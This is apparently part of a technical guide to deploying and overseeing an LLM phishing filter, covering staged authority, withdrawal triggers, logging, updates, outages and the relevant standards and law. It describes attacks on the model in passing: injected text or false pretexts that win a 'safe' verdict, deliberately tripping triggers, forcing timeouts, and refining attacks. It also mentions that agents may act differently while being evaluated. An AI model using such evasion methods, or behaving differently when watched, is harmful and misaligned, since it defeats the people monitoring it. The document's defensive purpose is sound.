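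In blind sampling, analysts regularly judge a random selection of delivered mail without knowing the filter's verdict. The sample must also include some flagged mail, because otherwise the analysts would know that the filter had passed every message. Checking 100 delivered messages a day takes five hours. In the example, those messages would normally include one phishing email every 20 days. If an attack cut the filter's recall from 95% to 50%, a week's sample would include three or four. The organisation would have evidence of a problem that might never show up in its queue of uncertain cases.

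Analysts make errors in a blind sample too. In Bono's trial, analysts working without AI wrongly flagged 35% of the legitimate emails that the agent had correctly passed. At that rate, they would flag about 35 harmless messages in a daily sample of 100, far more than the phishing messages the sample is meant to find. The rate should be lower for ordinary mail, because users had already found the trial emails suspicious. Even so, a second analyst should check every flagged message against outside evidence before the team counts it as a miss.

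Analysts may also become less alert when almost every message is harmless. In Bono's trial, a fifth of the emails were phishing, compared with one in 2,000 here. The trial supports hiding the verdict, but it didn't test blind sampling on live mail. The team can measure any loss of alertness by adding known phishing emails to the sample and counting how many the analysts catch.

### Confirming payments through another channel

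If an attacker sends an invoice email from the supplier's own mailbox, a careful analyst may find nothing wrong with it. The organisation can still avoid paying the attacker by confirming new bank details through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

When a message gives a new account number, the clerk puts the payment on hold and calls the supplier on a number that was on file before the message arrived. The clerk asks the supplier to state the new account number, rather than reading it out for the supplier to approve. A second employee compares the answer with the request and releases the payment if they match. Replying to the email or calling a number given in it would not verify the request, because the attacker might answer. A confirmation box in an AI assistant can't replace the call, because it shows what the assistant is about to do but not whether the supplier asked for it.

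The check fails if the attacker has already changed the phone number on file, so changes to contact details need the same confirmation. It also fails if staff skip it when a request seems urgent or comes from a senior manager. It does not protect passwords entered on a fake login page.

None of the experiments on AI advice or phishing training tested this procedure. The case for it is that the attacker has to control both the mailbox and the supplier's phone, however convincing the email is to the model or the clerk. It also takes little time. If an organisation has 500 suppliers and each changes banks once every five years, it has about 100 changes to confirm each year. At 15 minutes each, that takes 25 hours a year, half the time needed to review 1% of one day's mail.

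## Approving, monitoring and updating a deployed system

An organisation can phone to confirm new bank details, but not to check every message. For most mail it has to decide how much authority to give the model. It also needs a way to withdraw that authority if the model, the mail or the attacks change.

### Granting authority in stages

In a staged release, the model has no effect on mail at first and gains authority only after meeting limits the organisation set in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, recommends this approach for AI agents. It advises organisations to increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases and to reduce them again after failures. It gives no numerical limits, so each organisation has to work out its own.

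The limits apply to the whole filter. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages a day, they allow it to miss 50 phishing messages and wrongly quarantine 99 legitimate ones. Suppose the existing layers miss 100 phishing messages and wrongly quarantine 60 legitimate ones. Before the model is allowed to quarantine mail, there must be evidence that it can catch at least 50 of those 100 while adding no more than 39 false alarms. The model's own false positive rate can therefore be at most about 0.04%, less than half the overall limit of 0.1%.

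| Stage | Evidence required | Who signs off | What triggers withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent: the model only records verdicts | Adaptive attack tests, and proof that the model has no tools | Head of security operations | Delays to mail, or message content leaving approved systems |
| Flags: it adds warnings and alerts analysts | 30 days of silent running, with at least 50 extra phishing messages caught a day and false alarms within the limit for warnings | Head of security operations and the mail administrator | False alarms above that limit, or more alerts than analysts can check |
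| Quarantine: it can hold mail | 30 days of flags, with at most 39 extra false alarms a day and the limits met in each language | The same people, plus the departments whose mail it might hold | 58 or more extra false alarms in a day, or a breach of the limit in any language |
| Release: it can free quarantined mail or close alerts | About 750 varied attacks on quarantined phishing without one wrong release | The executive who answers for fraud losses | More than 4 phishing messages released in a day, or any release traced to manipulation |

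These numbers apply only to this example. The 750 comes from the earlier calculation that letting the model release mail does more harm than good if it releases more than about 0.4% of quarantined phishing. An organisation can stop at any stage, and many will have no reason to allow releases.

During the silent stage, analysts check every delivered message that the model would have flagged. If the model only just meets the limits, they check 89 messages a day, which takes about four and a half hours. They should remove any confirmed phishing from people's inboxes. Recall is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many of the unflagged messages were phishing. The team has to estimate that number from blind sampling and later reports.

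The model should receive the same prompt and message format in this stage as it will later. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that LLM agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, and any difference in the input could also change the verdicts. Languages in which the organisation receives little mail may need longer than 30 days. At 50 legitimate messages a day in Hindi, for example, it will take 60 days to collect the 3,000 needed to show a false positive rate below 0.1%.

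### Choosing withdrawal triggers

A trigger has to allow for chance. If the model causes an average of 39 false alarms a day, and they are independent, the daily count will have a standard deviation of about √39, or 6. A trigger at 40 would then go off by chance almost every other day, and one at 58 about once a year. But false alarms often aren't independent. One misjudged newsletter can produce hundreds at once, so the team should also count how many different mailings are involved.

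The trigger for withdrawing a model's authority should also match the harm that authority can do. If a model that can only add flags starts to miss more phishing, the team should repair it rather than switch it off, which would lose the phishing it still catches. False alarms are the better reason to withdraw authority from this model, while missed phishing is the better reason for a model that can release mail.

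Ordinary code should automatically withdraw the model's permission as soon as a trigger goes off. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour. Restoring a permission should require a new sign-off. But an attacker who learns the triggers might set one off deliberately, for example by sending mail that makes the model return unusable answers. If the code then switched off the whole model, the attacker would have removed a layer of the filter. The code should therefore withdraw only the affected permission and hold messages that resemble the ones that set off the trigger.

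### What to log and watch

For each message, the log should record the cleaned text, the results of outside lookups, the model and prompt versions, the model's full answer and the final action. Analysts need all of this to tell whether a wrong verdict came from the model, a failed lookup or the cleaning step. David C suggests that developers may need to log an LLM's full input and output, as well as its use of tools. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents should have no write access to logs, so that a misled agent can't erase the evidence.

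For a sample of mail, the filter can run the model on both the original and cleaned versions of each message, logging the extra verdict without acting on it. If the model judges the original "safe" and the cleaned version "phishing", the removed material probably affected the verdict. This is direct evidence of an attack that would have worked without cleaning, and published reports of real attacks lack such evidence. The opposite change is also worth checking, because cleaning may have deleted part of the lure.

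Operators need a baseline rate of malformed answers, refusals and timeouts for each model, since some models often break the required format without any attack. At a normal rate of 0.2%, the example filter would produce 200 unusable answers a day. Another 30 might go unnoticed in the total but would stand out if they all came from messages linking to one domain.

Clusters of near-identical messages can show that someone is adjusting an attack. The filter can group messages by shared wording, layout or links, then look for small changes between them. A series of blocked messages with steadily falling risk scores is a stronger warning than a large batch of exact copies. David C similarly says that an agent's failed tool calls might reveal the early stages of an attack. A vendor can spot a series of altered messages more easily than a single customer can, because the attacker may send each version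 to a different organisation.

The team will learn of some missed attacks only after delivery, through user reports, updated threat feeds or a fraudulent payment. It should rerun each one through the version that missed it, then add it to the test set. Cloudflare says the average daily number of user reports of missed phishing that imitates sales mail fell by two thirds in the first quarter of 2026. It also acknowledges that such reports depend on someone noticing the failure. A fall in reports could therefore mean better filtering, fewer attacks or more convincing ones, and the team needs blind sampling to determine which.

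Overall error rates can hide a serious problem in one language. Suppose 200 of the 99,000 legitimate messages a day are in Bangla and the model starts to wrongly flag 5% of them. That adds 10 false alarms to the usual 99, about as much as the total normally varies from day to day. Only a separate count for Bangla would show the change clearly.

### Changing the model or its prompt

A test result applies only to one combination of model, prompt, cleaning rules and outside evidence. Litvak's repaired prompt, for example, worked far better on some models than on others. A newer model may be better in general but still make new mistakes on an organisation's own mail.

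The safest way to update the system is to first run the new version alongside the old one without acting on its verdicts. Analysts then need to check only the messages on which the two disagree. Suppose the old version wrongly flags 3 of 3,000 legitimate test emails and the new version wrongly flags 12 different ones. The versions disagree on 15 emails, and the new one is wrong on 12 of them. If they were equally accurate, a result at least this bad for the new version would occur about 2% of the time.

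The team also has to repeat the adaptive attack tests, using attacks built against the new version. Changes to the system prompt need the same tests, even if they seem small. If the team has to change a prompt within an hour during an attack, it can run a short test on known phishing and legitimate mail, make the change, and complete the full tests afterwards.

The team should keep the last approved version so it can switch back. Switching back may be impossible with a hosted model if the developer has retired the old version. The organisation then has to go back a stage, or run the filter without the model, until the replacement passes.

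### When the model is unavailable

The example organisation receives about 4,200 messages an hour. If the model fails for an hour and the filter holds everything, more than 4,100 legitimate messages arrive late. If the filter relies on its other layers instead, about two more phishing messages get through, because the model normally catches 50 a day that those layers miss. When the model can only make the filter more suspicious of a message, delivering most of the mail during an outage is usually the better choice.

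While the model is down, the filter can still hold the riskiest messages, such as those with new bank details or from new domains that resemble a supplier's. Once the model is running again, it can check the mail that arrived during the outage, and the filter can remove any phishing the model finds. If the model has permission to release quarantined mail, that mail should stay in quarantine during the outage.

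The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people, but also that systems keep some functions working when others fail. During a complete outage, a mail filter can't refer every message to a person, so it has to rely on its remaining layers.

If the model repeatedly times out on one message but processes other mail normally, the filter should treat the timeout as suspicious and hold the message rather than apply the rules for outages. Otherwise an attacker could get a message delivered by making it too long or confusing for the model to process.

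### What official guidance asks for

The most relevant standard for this kind of system is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI. It grew out of the April 2025 specification that David C cites. The current version is 2.1.1, from December 2025, and national standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it.

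The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The requirements bind an organisation that claims to meet the standard or has agreed to it in a contract, but they are not law in themselves.

| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Operators test before deployment, and evaluate released models again before using them | Operators and developers use independent security testers |
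| Changes | Operators tell users before they update a model | Developers treat a major update as a new version, test it again, and log changes to system prompts |
| Monitoring | Operators log system and user actions | Operators analyse the logs for anomalies and gradual changes |
| Recovery | Developers and operators maintain and test incident and recovery plans | Operators can restore a known good state |

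ETSI requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks. However, it sets no maximum attack success rate or false positive rate, so a claim of conformity doesn't show how well a filter performs. An organisation has to set those limits itself.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on AI systems and possible defences. In its terms, rewriting an email to get a "safe" verdict is evasion, and filing false reports to corrupt a filter's training data is poisoning. A buyer can use this shared vocabulary to specify which attacks a test must cover, but the document imposes no duties. The March 2025 edition is the latest available, although a presentation by Vassilev lists a further edition without giving its year.

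The agencies' guidance on agents is also advisory. It mentions phishing emails that could make an email-monitoring agent download malware, and gives an assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of excessive permissions. Its strictest recommendation is that organisations use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this counts against any agent that reads private mail and closes alerts without approval. It counts less against a model that only adds flags, although that model still reads sensitive material.

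### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act imposes no duties specific to email filtering. Its heaviest obligations apply to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists the sensitive uses that qualify as high-risk, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The obligations for those uses start on December 2, 2027.

Critical infrastructure is the high-risk category that comes closest to covering email filters, because power and water companies also filter their mail. But the Act covers AI there only when it serves as a safety component. The amended definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes components that protect people's health and safety or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. According to *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* on ai-act-law.eu,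 components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components.

A recital helps courts interpret a law but isn't itself a rule. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take the same view of cybersecurity tools, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The Commission published the draft in May and consulted on it until July 23. An ordinary email filter therefore appears to fall outside the high-risk category. If an organisation also used the filter to evaluate staff, such as by ranking them on the phishing links they clicked, it would need to check whether that use falls under the employment category.

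Some general duties still apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and softened the duty on AI literacy. Organisations that provide or use AI must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but no longer have to ensure it. Since August 2, 2026, the Act's transparency rules have required chatbots to disclose that they are AI. An assistant that answers outsiders' mail might fall under these rules, whereas a filter that only returns verdicts doesn't converse with anyone. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025.

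Data protection law affects a filter more directly, because emails contain personal data. The general duties in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation apply, although it has no article on email filtering. The organisation must have a lawful basis for processing the mail, limit and protect what it keeps, and have a contract with any vendor that processes mail on its behalf. National rules on confidential communications and workplace monitoring can add further duties. An organisation should take legal advice before it stores full copies of messages or lets a vendor train on them.

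### Dividing the responsibility

Three organisations usually share the work, though ETSI notes that one can hold several roles. For example, an email security company that builds its filter on another company's model is a developer of the filter and may also operate it. The table shows a practical way to divide the work, which should be confirmed in the contract.

| Task | Model developer | Security vendor | Deploying organisation |
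|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tests | Tests the model and discloses weaknesses it can't fix | Tests the complete filter | Tests it on its own mail and languages |
| Changes | Announces new versions and retirement dates | Tests each change and gives customers notice | Decides whether the filter keeps its authority |
| Permissions | Documents what the model can do | Builds limits that the model can't override | Chooses how much authority to grant |
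| Monitoring | Looks for abuse of its service | Looks for attacks across customers | Samples delivered mail and reports misses |

Even if each organisation's tests are reasonable, together they can leave a gap. For example, if the developer measures whether the model obeys injected commands, the vendor measures recall on ordinary phishing, and the buyer relies on both results, nobody has tested whether a false pretext can get a malicious email past the filter. The buyer should check for such gaps, because its own staff and money are at risk.

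### What a buyer should ask

David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk. These questions can help a buyer tell them apart:

- Can the model release mail or close alerts, and can the buyer turn that permission off?
- What share of adaptive attacks succeeded, after how many attempts, and who ran the test?
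- What were the false positive rate and recall on ordinary mail with exactly the same settings?
- What are the separate results for injected commands, false pretexts and harmless padding?
- What are the error rates in each language the buyer receives, and how many messages did the vendor test?
- How much notice does the vendor give before it changes the model, system prompt or cleaning rules, and can the buyer run both versions side by side?
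- What happens to mail if the model is unavailable or gives an unusable answer?
- Which logs can the buyer see, and do they record the model and prompt versions?
- Who stores the buyer's mail, for how long, and does anyone train on it?
- May the buyer run its own attack tests?

The contract should include the notice period, because ETSI's standard doesn't specify one. A vendor may reasonably refuse to reveal its system prompt or the wording of successful attacks, but it can still provide the success rates, because an attacker can't learn from them what to write. If it refuses those too, the buyer can run its own tests during the silent stage or limit the model to adding flags.
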